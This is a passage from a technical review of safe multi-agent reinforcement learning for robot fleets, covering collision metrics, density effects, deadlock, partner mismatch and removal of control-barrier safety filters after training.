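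$$\text{mean number of neighbours}\;\approx\;(N-1)\,\frac{\pi R^2}{l^2}$$

The sensing radius is 0.5, so $\pi R^2$ is about 0.785. In 2D training, the mean number of neighbors within sensing range is $7\times0.785/16\approx0.3$. In the densest 8 by 8 test, it is $1{,}023\times0.785/64\approx12.6$, or about 11.9 after allowing for agents near the edges. On the 32 by 32 area, it is 0.8.

The dense test differs from training more than these averages show. If agents are placed at random, an agent in training has three or more neighbours about 0.3% of the time, and it can never have more than seven because training uses eight agents. In the densest test, more than 90% of the agents away from the edges would have more than seven. Moving agents bunch up, so the true shares differ somewhat.

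Enlarging the area also makes trips longer. Two random points in a square of side $l$ are about $0.52\,l$ apart on average, so a typical trip grows from 2.1 units on the training area to 16.7 on the 32 by 32 area. At the same density, each agent then passes about eight times as many others on its way. A lower safety rate in the larger area may simply reflect these longer trips. Researchers can avoid this by drawing each goal within a fixed distance of the agent's start.

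To separate the effects of team size and density, a test has to vary one while holding the other constant. GCBF+ trains with 8 agents on a 4 by 4 area. Compared with that setup, 32 agents on an 8 by 8 area increase the team size at the same density, 8 agents on a 2 by 2 area keep the team size but quadruple the density, and 32 agents on a 4 by 4 area increase both.

### What a safety score counts

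Zhang and colleagues report the share of agents that avoid every collision (the safety rate), the share that reach their goals by the end of the run (the reach rate) and the share that do both (the success rate). If the safety and reach rates are both 90%, the success rate can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how many agents fail at both.

A large team can have a high safety rate per agent and still have collisions in almost every run. With a 99% rate, about ten of 1,024 agents are in a collision. If agents failed independently, the chance of a run without any collision would be $0.99^{1024}$, or about 1 in 30,000. Collisions between agents involve at least two of them, so treating the ten as about five independent pairs is more realistic, but the chance is still only 0.6%.

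| Agents | Mean number in a collision | Collision-free runs, if agents fail independently | Collision-free runs, if independent pairs collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 92% | 96% |
| 32 | 0.3 | 72% | 85% |
| 128 | 1.3 | 28% | 53% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |

Every row has a 99% safety rate. Real collisions may cluster more than assumed in either column. If every agent crashed in 1% of runs and none crashed in the others, the safety rate and the share of collision-free runs would both be 99%. Researchers can't work out that share from the safety rate, so they have to report it separately.

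*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports the share of episodes with a collision, but for arrivals it reports the share of agents that reached their goals. In one setting with three agents, that share was 95.4%. At least one agent could have failed to reach its goal in as few as 4.6% of episodes, if all three always failed together, or as many as 13.8%, if no two failed in the same episode.

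*Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which an episode fails if any robot collides or if time runs out before the whole team has arrived. This rule suits jobs that need every robot, such as carrying a load together. It also becomes harder to meet as robots are added, even if each robot is as reliable as before. A team of 32 robots that each independently succeed 99% of the time would succeed in about 72% of episodes.

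The safety rate also depends on the length of a run. If agents collided at a constant rate, a safety rate of 99% over 100 steps would fall to about 66% over 4,096 steps. Collisions per robot-hour are easier to compare across runs of different lengths. A 99% safety rate over two minutes means each robot collides about once every three and a half hours of driving. A fleet of 32 would have a collision roughly every 13 minutes.

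Averaging results over several team sizes also hides how quickly safety declines as robots are added. Geles and colleagues report that policies trained through league play had an average crash rate of 23.3% across all numbers of racing drones, compared with 78.0% for policies trained alone. These averages are a fair summary of which method was safer, but they don't show the effect of adding each drone.

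### A constant risk per pair

Dividing collisions by the number of pairs of agents seems a natural way to compare teams of different sizes. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) propose this in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for a simulated task in which $N$ agents must cover $N$ landmarks in a square without colliding. They count the pairs that overlap at every step, then average over steps and episodes. A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so three agents make 3 pairs and ten make 45.

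The table gives their results for one setting of the safety weight. The last column, calculated from the others, is the mean number of overlaps each agent is involved in per step, which equals the rate per pair multiplied by $N-1$.

| Agents | Pairs | Overlapping pairs per step | Rate per pair | Overlaps per agent per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0103 | 0.0017 | 0.0052 |
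| 6 | 15 | 0.0289 | 0.0019 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0534 | 0.0012 | 0.0107 |

The raw count of overlaps rose nearly 16-fold from three agents to ten, while the rate per pair stayed between 0.001 and 0.002. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that the apparent decline in safety comes almost entirely from having more pairs to count. That reasonably explains the higher count, but agents did collide more often. Each agent in the team of ten was in nearly five times as many overlaps as an agent in the team of three, because it had nine others to hit instead of two. The whole team went from about one overlap every 300 steps to one every 19.

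A constant rate per pair is also a weak sign of skill in an area of fixed size. Agents that moved at random and ignored one another would have a constant rate too, because the chance that two of them overlap depends on their size and the size of the area, not on how many others are present. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues shrank the agents in larger teams to prevent overcrowding, from a radius of 0.08 for three or four agents to about 0.05 for ten. Ignoring the edges, two agents at random positions would overlap about 2% of the time at the larger size and 0.8% at the smaller one. Compared with these random rates, avoidance got worse as the team grew, since the trained team of three had about one eighteenth of its random rate and the team of ten had about one seventh.

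The comparison is rough because agents gather at landmarks rather than spreading out at random. The study is also inconsistent about the collision distance. It defines the score using twice the agent's radius and describes the score as the same signal that training penalises, but it gives that signal a fixed threshold of 0.2. If the score used 0.2 throughout, the random rate would be about 3% for every team and the avoidance would have stayed roughly constant.

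The experiment also did not test a frozen policy on larger teams. The input to the network grows from 16 numbers with three agents to 30 with ten, so each team size needs its own network. The results come from two random seeds. They are useful for understanding the scores but provide little evidence on whether a policy trained with three agents is safe with ten.

### What the tests leave out

Simulated collisions often have no physical effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents keep moving after they collide, and in Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' tests, they pass through each other. A delivery robot that hit another in an aisle would probably stop and become an obstacle for the robots behind it, but the simulations omit this effect. They can also count a robot as having reached its goal after a crash that would have disabled it, which inflates the reach rate but not the success rate.

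Tests usually give all agents the same policy, as they do for GCBF+. The MPC planner in the same tests predicts its neighbours' motion by assuming that they keep a constant velocity. Testing with identical partners is appropriate for a closed fleet, but robots that will share a warehouse with forklifts and another supplier's robots need to be tested in mixed teams. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* includes a test in which some agents follow a different policy. Geles and colleagues likewise raced drones that had not trained together.

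Tests often give robots better sensing than they would have in practice. The networks of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues receive the exact positions and velocities of both agents in each pair. Even in the hardware tests of GCBF+, the drones had no laser scanners, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the scanner readings from the drones' tracked positions. A laptop also computed the policy's commands and sent them by radio, so the flights didn't test whether each drone could run the policy on its own computer. The wheeled robots of Xiao and colleagues have more realistic sensing, with 36 laser beams that cover only the half-circle in front of each robot.

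A safety rate can't detect deadlock, because robots that block one another until time runs out all count as safe. A fleet that never moved would score 100%. The reach rate falls when robots get stuck, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that is permanently blocked from one that needed another ten seconds. If the time limit is generous, a robot that waits for a minute and a half at an empty junction still counts as having arrived. Zhang and colleagues measure such delays for one of their robot models by dividing the time GCBF+ takes to reach the goal by the time the nominal controller takes alone.

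Computing limits can remove competing methods just as the test becomes difficult. Zhang and colleagues could not run a centralised CBF filter with more than 32 agents. They stopped testing decentralised filters and MPC at 256 because a single computer had to do the work of every robot. In a real fleet, each robot would do its own computing, so this limit comes from the simulation rather than the methods. At 1,024 agents without obstacles, they compared GCBF+ only with InforMARL and an earlier version of GCBF+. Centralised filters have a more fundamental limit, because the number of pairs they have to check grows with the square of the team size. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for a joint filter with 20 agents, a third of the time available.

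Hardware teams are much smaller than simulated ones. The Zhang and colleagues project page shows simulations with up to 512 agents and flights with at most eight drones, the number used in training. Gadipudi and colleagues flew up to five. Such flights test whether a policy copes with real motors and delays, but not with a larger team. They can still be demanding if the starting positions force encounters. Zhang and colleagues placed drones in a circle and had each swap places with the one opposite, so all of them had to cross the middle. Random starts in a large hall may produce few encounters this difficult. Six drones completed the swap 32 times without a collision, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% per trial.

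### What a test report should state

A report should give the number of agents, the floor area, the sensing radius and the robots' size for both training and testing. Together these determine how many neighbours a robot has and how much room it has to avoid them. The mean number of neighbours is helpful, but the largest number in training and the share of test time spent above it would show more directly how far testing went beyond the training conditions.

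When reporting safety results, researchers should give the number of runs with any collision, the collision rate per agent and the length of the runs. They should also say what happens to a robot after it collides, what its partners are, what it senses and how many robots failed to arrive. If a competing method is missing from the largest tests, they should say whether it was unsafe or merely too slow to simulate.

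Suppose engineers train eight delivery robots in a hall of 100 square metres and then test 32 there in simulation, so that each has about four neighbours instead of one. In 300 ten-minute runs, three pairs of robots collide, each in a different run. The safety rate per robot is 99.94%, and 99% of the runs have no collision. The fleet drove for 1,600 robot-hours, so it had one collision about every 530 robot-hours, or every 17 hours with all 32 robots at work. A site manager could use the 17-hour figure to decide whether the robots are safe enough, provided that the simulated robots stop when they crash and the test included people and forklifts.

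## Whether small-team training keeps large teams safe

Engineers can train eight delivery robots together on one graphics processor, but a large warehouse may need hundreds. Researchers who favour local certificates expect the eight-robot policy to keep the larger fleet safe, because each robot still deals only with those around it. Researchers who favour varied training expect this only if the larger fleet's crowds and partners resemble those in training. Some policies have worked well in teams more than a hundred times larger than the one they trained in, while others got worse when the team doubled.

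### Results in larger teams

| Study | Agents in training | Agents in the test | Density compared with training | Measure | Result in the largest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, no obstacles | 8 | 8 to 1,024 | Up to 32 times | Agents that avoid every collision | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 128 obstacles | 8 | 1,024 | 2 times in 2D, 0.6 times in 3D | Agents that arrive without a collision | Over 98% |
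| Qin and colleagues, drones | 8 | Up to 1,024 | Not stated | Share of time outside the danger zone | 97%, or 99.5% with run-time correction |
| Geles and colleagues, league play | 4 | Up to 8 | Twice as many drones on one track | Average share of the race flown | 56% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Not stated | 5 to 8 | Not stated | Trials in which the whole team arrives without a collision | 68% |

The results can't be ranked because each study measures something different. A safety rate of 80% among 1,024 agents means that about 200 of them collide within roughly two minutes. Def-MARL, also trained with 8 agents, had a safety rate of 99.5% with 512 agents, but at the same density as in training.

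The type of robot also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested GCBF+ on five kinds of simulated robot, and every method they compared had a lower success rate on the two with the most complex motion, a car-like robot and a full model of the Crazyflie drone. GCBF+ had a success rate of over 55% on these two, so almost 45% of the agents may not have arrived safely. InforMARL, which learns from rewards and penalties, was 44 percentage points lower on the car and 45 lower on the drone. GCBF+ did best in the tests with obstacles, where the robots had simpler dynamics as well as more room.

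Qin and colleagues give the clearest figures on how safety changes with team size. Their method can correct a command at run time if it violates the learned barrier condition. The table shows how often drones in a simulated maze were too close together and how often commands needed correction.

| Agents | Unsafe time without correction | Unsafe time with correction | Steps that needed correction |
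|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 32 | 1.31% | 0.13% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 2.59% | 0.44% | 16.6% |

The need for correction rises quickly up to 32 agents and then almost levels off. This fits the local view, because a robot in a team of eight has at most seven neighbours, but once a team is large enough to fill a neighbourhood, extra robots at the same density create few new situations. Unsafe time still doubled between 32 and 1,024 agents without the correction, and more than tripled with it. Greater density may explain part of this rise, since Qin and colleagues enlarged the area for larger teams of ground robots but don't say whether they did so for the drones.

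Unsafe time also can't be converted into the safety rate that GCBF+ uses, which is the share of agents that avoid every collision. Suppose agents are unsafe for 2.6% of a 1,000-step run on average. The safety rate is zero if every agent spends 26 steps too close to another, but 97.4% if 2.6% of the agents are too close throughout and the rest are never at risk.

Some scores in these studies barely measure safety. Qin and colleagues also report an average reward, in which an agent gains 10 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 each time it enters the danger zone. An agent that reaches its goal after entering the danger zone four times scores 6, while one that stays safely where it started scores 0. SS-MARL's success rate with 96 agents, described earlier, counted only arrivals. The share of the race a drone completes is closer to a safety measure, since a crash ends its race, but a drone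 that crashes on the last lap still scores higher than one that crashes at the first gate.

### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

A simple piece of theory shows when a graph neural network should work on larger teams. A network that passes messages once uses information only from a robot's neighbours, and one that passes them $k$ times uses information from up to $k$ links away. Let $\nu$ stand for one possible neighbourhood, including the positions and speeds of everyone in it. Let $e(\nu)$ be the probability that the policy breaks its safety condition there, and let $p_{\text{train}}(\nu)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(\nu)$ be how often that neighbourhood occurs in training and testing. Then

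$$\underbrace{\sum_{\nu}p_{\text{test}}(\nu)\,e(\nu)}_{\text{error in the large team}}\ \le\ B\ \underbrace{\sum_{\nu}p_{\text{train}}(\nu)\,e(\nu)}_{\text{error in training}},\qquad B=\max_{\nu}\frac{p_{\text{test}}(\nu)}{p_{\text{train}}(\nu)}$$

If no neighbourhood is more than twice as common in the large team as in training, the error rate can at most double, whether the team has 30 robots or 3,000. But if the large team produces neighbourhoods that never occurred in training, $B$ is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

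The GCBF+ experiments include both situations. In two-dimensional training, only about 0.3% of randomly placed agents have three or more neighbours. With 1,024 agents at the same density, the share would be about 0.8%. It is nearly 5% in the large test with obstacles, which had twice the training density. In the densest test it is almost 100%, and most neighbourhoods are larger than any in training.

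These shares show how a weakness can stay hidden. A policy might fail only when it has three or more neighbours, and then only 1% of the time. It would fail in 0.003% of cases in training, which engineers could easily overlook. The same policy would fail in 0.008% of cases in a larger team at the same density, and in nearly 1% in the densest test.

The way a network combines its neighbours also affects how well it copes with a crowd. GCBF+ divides a fixed total of attention among the neighbours according to their scores. If one dangerous neighbour scores $s$ and the other $n-1$ score zero, the dangerous one gets a weight of

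$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n-1}$$

With $s=3$, the weight is 0.91 among three neighbours, 0.63 among thirteen and 0.25 among the sixty that can fit within range on a flat floor. A warning that dominates among a few neighbours can therefore have little influence among many. Raising the score to $s=6$ keeps the weight at 0.87 among sixty, but training with few neighbours does little to push the network towards such high scores. The networks of Qin and colleagues keep the largest value of each feature, so harmless neighbours can't dilute a warning in this way.

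Two conditions of the theory hold only partly, even when the small and large teams have the same density. A robot's safety can depend on robots outside its sensing radius, so the relevant neighbourhood is larger than the one it observes. The formula also takes as given how often each neighbourhood occurs in the large team, but the policy helps determine this. If robots pause at a junction, a queue forms, creating neighbourhoods that were rare when the robots set off.

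The learning theory of Qin and colleagues has a similar gap. Their bound on each agent's error rate grows only with the logarithm of the team size $N$. Going from 8 to 1,024 agents adds about $4.9\,\mu/z$, where $z$ is the number of training trajectories per agent and $\mu$ is an unspecified constant. But the bound covers only the training distribution, and it limits each agent's error rate separately. If every agent has a 0.1% chance of violating its condition during a run, the chance that at least one does is at most 0.8% in a team of eight but could be as high as 100% in a team of 1,024.

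### Robots that can't stop at once

Unfamiliar neighbourhoods can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tested GCBFv0, an older version of their method, on two kinds of robot. It did about as well as GCBF+ on robots that set their velocity directly, and far worse on robots that control only their acceleration. Both kinds were tested with the same team sizes in the same 8 by 8 area, so the crowds were similarly unfamiliar to both. The main difference was that the second kind needs time to stop.

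This fits the earlier explanation of conflicting constraints, which are harder to resolve when robots have momentum. Unlike GCBF+, GCBFv0 also labels states as safe without properly checking whether the robots can still brake. The results for car-like robots also fit this explanation, because their success rates were lower than those of simpler ground robots even though their largest test had a quarter of the density.

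But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conflicts between neighbours. A robot with poor safety labels may also brake too late for a single obstacle. Another possible cause, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that GCBFv0 trains its policy to imitate a nominal controller that ignores safety. A direct test would record how often, shortly before a collision, no combination of actions would satisfy the safety conditions of all nearby robots at once.

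The hand-written barriers in the same study show how such conflicts can force a trade-off between safety and progress. With $\alpha=0.1$, which lets robots approach one another only slowly, the robots were about as safe as with GCBF+, but many never reached their goals. With $\alpha=1$, they could approach faster, but safety fell because they needed more braking or steering than their limits permitted. Adding robots makes both problems worse, because there are more approaches to control and less room to evade.

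### Deadlock as a cost of safety

As the area gets more crowded, a smaller share of GCBF+ agents reach their goals. The share stays near 100% for InforMARL, but its safety rate falls sharply. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to deadlock. GCBF+ starts from a nominal controller that heads for the goal, and changes that controller's actions only as much as safety requires. When two robots block each other, nothing makes either one back away and go around. InforMARL's training rewards agents for reaching their goals, so they can learn to take detours, but they can also learn to accept some collisions.

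InforMARL's high arrival rate includes agents that collided on the way, so it doesn't prove that a safe way through the crowd existed. With 1,024 agents, GCBF+ had a higher success rate than InforMARL despite its deadlocks.

Robots that have already arrived can cause much of the congestion. If robots stay at their goals and others must keep at least 0.1 units away, measured centre to centre, then robots parked at 1,024 randomly placed goals would close off roughly 40% of the 8 by 8 area. The figure is under 2% in training and about 3% in the large two-dimensional test with obstacles, which may be one reason why over 98% of agents succeeded in that test. Drones have more room to go around each other, and even at the highest density in three dimensions, parked drones would close off only about 6% of the space. If deadlock around occupied goals is the main problem, arrival rates should fall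 less for drones than for ground robots at the same number of agents per unit of space.

Slow progress can also look like deadlock. In a test with 1,024 agents that control their acceleration, about 90% reached their goals within ten times the time the nominal controller alone would have taken. A trip that should take 10 seconds might therefore take up to 100, close to the two-minute limit. Some robots counted as stuck may only have needed more time, which researchers could check by extending the runs.

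Xiao and colleagues found a similar trade-off in much smaller teams. Their robots used a safety filter based on laser readings, and none collided in 100 trials at each team size. But as teams grew, the whole team arrived in time less often.

| Robots | Whole team arrived | Ran out of time | Arrival rate per robot, if robots fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 12% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 84% | 16% | 97.1% |
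| 7 | 78% | 22% | 96.5% |
| 8 | 68% | 32% | 95.3% |

Part of this decline follows from the strict scoring rule described earlier. If each robot had stayed as reliable as in the team of five, a team of eight would have succeeded in about 81% of trials. It succeeded in 68%, so crowding probably made individual robots less reliable too. Xiao and colleagues explain that the first robots to arrive block the space around the goals, and the filter stops the others from pushing through. The later robots then wander or wait until time runs out.

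The absence of collisions is good evidence that the filter works in these conditions, though 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%. It is weaker evidence about small-team training, because the study doesn't report the size of the training team or whether each team size had its own policy. The result also depends on the filter. In a separate test with the same arrival distance, 31% of trials ended in a collision when the filter was off.

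Deadlock is less harmful than a collision, but it can still cause harm. A stuck delivery robot can block an emergency exit, and a hovering drone will eventually run out of battery. Engineers can reduce deadlock without weakening the safety condition by spacing out the goals, sending robots away once they have unloaded, or adding a planner that decides which robot goes first. Zhang and colleagues are studying such a planner.

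### Partners that behave differently

A policy can fail even when the team is no larger than in training. Geles and colleagues trained racing drones together, and each drone had its own network and flew its own racing line. When they raced four copies of one network against each other, all four chose the same line and lost the separation that had kept them safe.

Delivery robots could develop the same dependence. Suppose two of them train together at a junction, and one learns to always go first and the other to always wait. Together they are safe and fast, but two copies of the first robot would collide, and two copies of the second would wait for each other indefinitely. Training both robots with a single shared network prevents this failure, because the network has to work with copies of itself, but it doesn't prepare the robots for a forklift that never waits.

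Policies trained alone did even worse when racing against others. They all take nearly the same fastest route, so races between four copies had an 85% probability of a collision at the first gate. This helps explain why, on average, they crashed more than three times as often as league-play policies.

Comparing league play with ordinary self-play is more informative. Both used four-drone races, and both policies completed about 90% of the race against three copies of themselves. The league policy's performance declined less as more drones joined. The main difference was that its training opponents included reckless and unfamiliar ones. Training with a few varied partners therefore seems to help in larger groups too, perhaps because crowding causes the same kind of close encounters as reckless opponents do.

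Even so, the league policy completed only 56% of the race with eight drones. One possible explanation is that each drone simply had more opponents to hit. To check this, suppose crashes happen at a constant rate along the track, and let $H$ be the expected number of crashes per drone over a full race distance. The average share of the race flown is then

$$\frac{1-e^{-H}}{H}$$

A completion rate of 90% with four drones corresponds to $H\approx0.21$, or 0.07 per opponent. At the same risk per opponent, eight drones would have $H\approx0.5$ and complete about 79% of the race. The observed 56% corresponds to $H\approx1.3$, or 0.19 per opponent, which is more than double the risk with four drones. This estimate is rough because crashes may cluster at the first gate, where all the drones arrive at about the same time, but it suggests that crowding made each encounter harder to handle.

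The real races had a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Drones completed every race with two or three competitors and averaged 91% completion with four. There were only three races at each size, so a single bad race could account for the difference. If the difference is real, crowding on this track begins to lower completion even with numbers of drones covered in training.

Unfamiliar partners may also explain why the MPC planner in the GCBF+ tests became less safe in larger teams. The planner assumes that neighbours keep a constant velocity, and this assumption worked worst with robots that can change velocity instantly, the kind on which GCBFv0 did well. A GCBF+ robot doesn't need this assumption, because its neighbours run the policy it trained with. Its advantage over MPC therefore comes partly from familiar partners, and could shrink in a warehouse with people or another supplier's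 robots.

### Robots outside the sensing radius

A robot can also lack the information to choose well, even in a familiar neighbourhood. In *CoDiMAD*, Tao, Xin and colleagues (2026) study teams that don't communicate. They train an expert policy that receives the positions of all robots, then train a second policy to imitate it from local observations alone. This imitation is difficult because the expert may respond differently to situations that look the same to a single robot.

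For example, a delivery robot meets another head-on while a third approaches from the left or right, just out of range. The expert passes on the side away from the third robot, but the delivery robot's local observation is the same in both cases. A policy trained to minimise the squared difference from the expert's command learns the average of left and right, which is to drive straight at the oncoming robot.

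Tao and colleagues prove that such averaging occurs when the expert's possible commands form clearly separate groups. To avoid it, they use a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a command step by step. Different starting noise can lead to a left or a right command, but rarely to their average. The model trains with 200 refinement steps but uses 20 on the robot to save time.

However, robots can each choose decisively and still get in each other's way. If two robots meet head-on in an aisle and each chooses its own left or right at random, they pick the same side half the time. They can correct the mistake at the next step if there is enough room, but the diffusion model doesn't coordinate their choices. The method also has no separate safety constraint, and it learns only from the expert's successful, collision-free runs, so it gets few examples of how to recover from a mistake.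 *CoDiMAD* did better than the methods it was compared with on three cooperative tasks, but that isn't evidence that a larger team would stay safe.

The averaging argument also applies to GCBF+, whose policy learns from a program that uses the state of the whole team. If the program outputs different commands for the same local observation, the policy can't match them all, so its imitation error can't fall to zero. GCBF+ minimises the distance to the program's command, rather than the squared distance. With two commands, this favours the more common one, so averaging is less of a risk. But a larger team has more arrangements of robots outside the sensing radius, and the command that was more common in training may be wrong in that team.

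### Experiments that would separate the causes

Training in small teams seems enough to keep a larger fleet safe, at least in simulation, when the fleet has the same density as in training, simple dynamics and identical robots. The evidence is much weaker for dense crowds, mixed traffic and vehicles that need time to stop. Existing tests usually change several of these conditions at once, so they can't show which one a designer should address first.

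A better experiment would vary team size, density and partners separately for one trained policy. Researchers could train a policy on eight robots, then test it in teams of 8, 64 and 512 at one, four and sixteen times the training density, keeping trip length the same. They could repeat each test with copies of the policy, policies from another training run, and vehicles that never give way as partners. If the local view is right, collisions per robot-hour should hardly change with team size when density and partners stay the same. If collisions do rise, something beyond the immediate neighbourhood matters, such as queues or robots outside the sensing radius.

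Such a comparison needs more runs for small teams than for large ones. Researchers need about 3,000 robot-hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that robots collide less than once per 1,000 robot-hours. A two-minute run with 512 robots provides about 17 robot-hours, so 176 runs would be enough if collisions are independent. A team of eight robots would need more than 11,000 runs.

Researchers should also vary the training. One policy could train with eight robots in a large hall and another with eight in a small one, for the same number of simulated steps. A third could train with the same eight surrounded by fifty extra robots that follow simple fixed rules. Because the extra robots don't learn, they add much less computation than fifty more learning robots would. If the third policy stayed safe in a dense team of 512, crowding during training would matter more than the number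 of robots that learn together.

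## Whether the safety filter can be removed after training

Engineers who train delivery robots behind a safety filter can leave the filter running in the warehouse or switch it off. If left on, it checks every command against current measurements, so it can still stop a robot whose policy chooses an unsafe command in an unfamiliar aisle. But it takes computing time, and a joint filter for a whole team needs every robot's state and proposed command. A policy that has learned to satisfy the constraint is faster and can run on local observations, but in a new situation it relies only on what it learned in training.

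Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CBF-RL* for removing the filter after training, at least on humanoid robots. A humanoid has little spare computing power and only noisy estimates of its own state. A filter computes its corrections from those estimates, whereas a policy trained with noise can learn commands that are safe despite it.

### What a filter hides during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. In the shelf example, the filter allows at most 0.5 metres per second when the robot is one metre from the shelf. If the policy proposes 0.6, 1 or 2 metres per second, the robot drives at 0.5 each time and earns the same reward. The critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, therefore learns to give all three proposals the same estimate. Nothing pushes the policy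 back towards 0.5, so the robot may drive at 2 metres per second once the filter is removed.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe action aliasing, in which the safety filter maps different unsafe commands to the same safe command. They prove that when the safe commands form a convex set, this happens to all unsafe commands on a line perpendicular to the set's boundary. A perfect critic assigns those commands the same value, so it provides no gradient along that line to move the policy towards the safe set. In their simulated quadrotor example, the policy settled on an unsafe command, and the filtered version of that command wasn't the best one available.

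The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy gets no practice at escaping them. Once the filter is removed, a small error can bring a robot closer to an obstacle than it ever came in training. Gadipudi and colleagues measured the combined effect in a simulation with three robots and four obstacles. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy with a filter in place. When they then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes.

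### Penalising corrections

A common remedy is to penalise the policy whenever the filter has to correct it. With a penalty equal to the squared size of the correction, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 metres per second in the shelf example cost 0.01, 0.25 and 2.25, so the critic is no longer flat. CBF-RL combines a filter during training with a reward term of this kind:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\{0,\ \dot h+\alpha h\}+\Big(e^{-\|u-u_{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\Big)$$

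Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change under the proposed command $u$, $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the filter's corrected command and $\sigma$ is a scale. Both parts are zero if $u$ is safe. Yang and colleagues tested each ingredient on a simulated robot that sets its velocity directly and must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on at run time | Filter off at run time |
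|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Policies trained with a filter that was then removed succeeded less often than policies trained without one (38.7% compared with 51.4%). Most of the improvement in success without a run-time filter came from the safety reward. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points more, which is within chance for 1,000 layouts. When the robot's motion was randomly disturbed, policies trained with both the reward and the filter succeeded more often than those trained with the reward alone (91.7% compared with 87.6%).

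In the same table, removing the filter from the policy trained with both ingredients raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is evidence for keeping it. This test doesn't settle the argument about humanoids, because the disturbances affected the robot's motion and not its sensors. Yang and colleagues also ran their policies without a filter on a real Unitree G1, in demonstrations without failure rates. The robot walked around obstacles when its operator's commands would have led into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps that tripped a policy trained without the CBF terms.

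### Distilling the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues use two other remedies, one for each thing the filter hides. To keep the critic from overvaluing unsafe proposals, they train it only on commands that the robots executed, using implicit Q-learning (IQL). The critic never has to estimate the value of driving at 2 metres per second, because no robot did so. They then train the policy to imitate the executed commands, giving more weight to those that led to better results and those that the filter had corrected.

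The training software creates artificial near-collisions to supply the missing ones. It places simulated robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another, and heading towards it. A simple controller proposes a command, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to output the corrected command. No robot carries out these commands, so training stays free of collisions. These artificial states make up 40% of the imitation examples. The rest are recorded states, and in half of those the robots are slightly displaced.

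Training uses a joint filter with access to the whole team, but the resulting policy can run on each robot's local observations. Gadipudi and colleagues call this distillation.

### What the bound covers

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much an imperfect copy of the filter can cost. Let the residual $\nu$ be the speed by which the policy exceeds what the filter's condition allows:

$$\nu=\max\{0,\ -\alpha h-\dot h\}$$

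A robot that approaches the shelf at 0.6 metres per second where 0.5 is allowed has a residual of 0.1. If a robot starts in the safe set and its residual never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then at all times

$$h\ \ge\ -\frac{\bar\nu}{\alpha}$$

Errors don't add up over a long run, because the condition requires the robot to back away once $h$ is negative. At $h=-\bar\nu/\alpha$ the required speed is $\bar\nu$, so a policy that falls short by at most $\bar\nu$ will not move any further into the unsafe region.

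In the experiments with robots that set their velocity directly, $\alpha$ was 3 per second and $h$ reached zero 7.5 centimetres before contact with an obstacle. A residual of up to 0.15 metres per second lets the robot go at most 5 centimetres into that margin, so it stays at least 2.5 centimetres from the obstacle. The bound rules out contact as long as the residual stays below $3\times0.075=0.225$ metres per second.

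This result holds only for single-integrator dynamics, in which a robot sets its velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a weaker bound with an extra term for the length of the time step. That term matters because, in a simulated worst case, a robot moving sideways past an obstacle used up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin. They therefore rely on tests for these robots, which include all those in the larger-team and hardware experiments below.

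Training also limits the average residual, not the largest one. To get from the average to a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that the imitation examples cover the states the robots will meet. If no region of states is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as among the examples, then for each obstacle, wall or pair of robots and each time step,

$$\Pr(\text{collision})\ \le\ \frac{C\ \mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

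where the average is over the imitation examples and $\rho$ is the safety margin. This is a loose limit. With $C=1$ and a typical residual of 0.05 metres per second, about what they measured for one policy, it is $(0.05/0.225)^2\approx5\%$ per step for one obstacle. Over 20 steps, or one second, it no longer rules anything out.

Distribution shift affects the result through $C$. Like the earlier bound for larger teams, the result doesn't apply if deployment produces crowds that never occur in the training examples. One policy, trained with five velocity-controlled robots and four obstacles, collided in 0.7% of episodes in that setting and in 16.3% with sixteen robots and two obstacles. Across 21 policies tested in their own training settings, a lower training loss went with fewer collisions. The loss is therefore a useful guide to safety in familiar conditions, but engineers can't use it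 to predict the effect of new conditions, because a policy's training loss is the same wherever it is deployed.

### How the distilled policies performed

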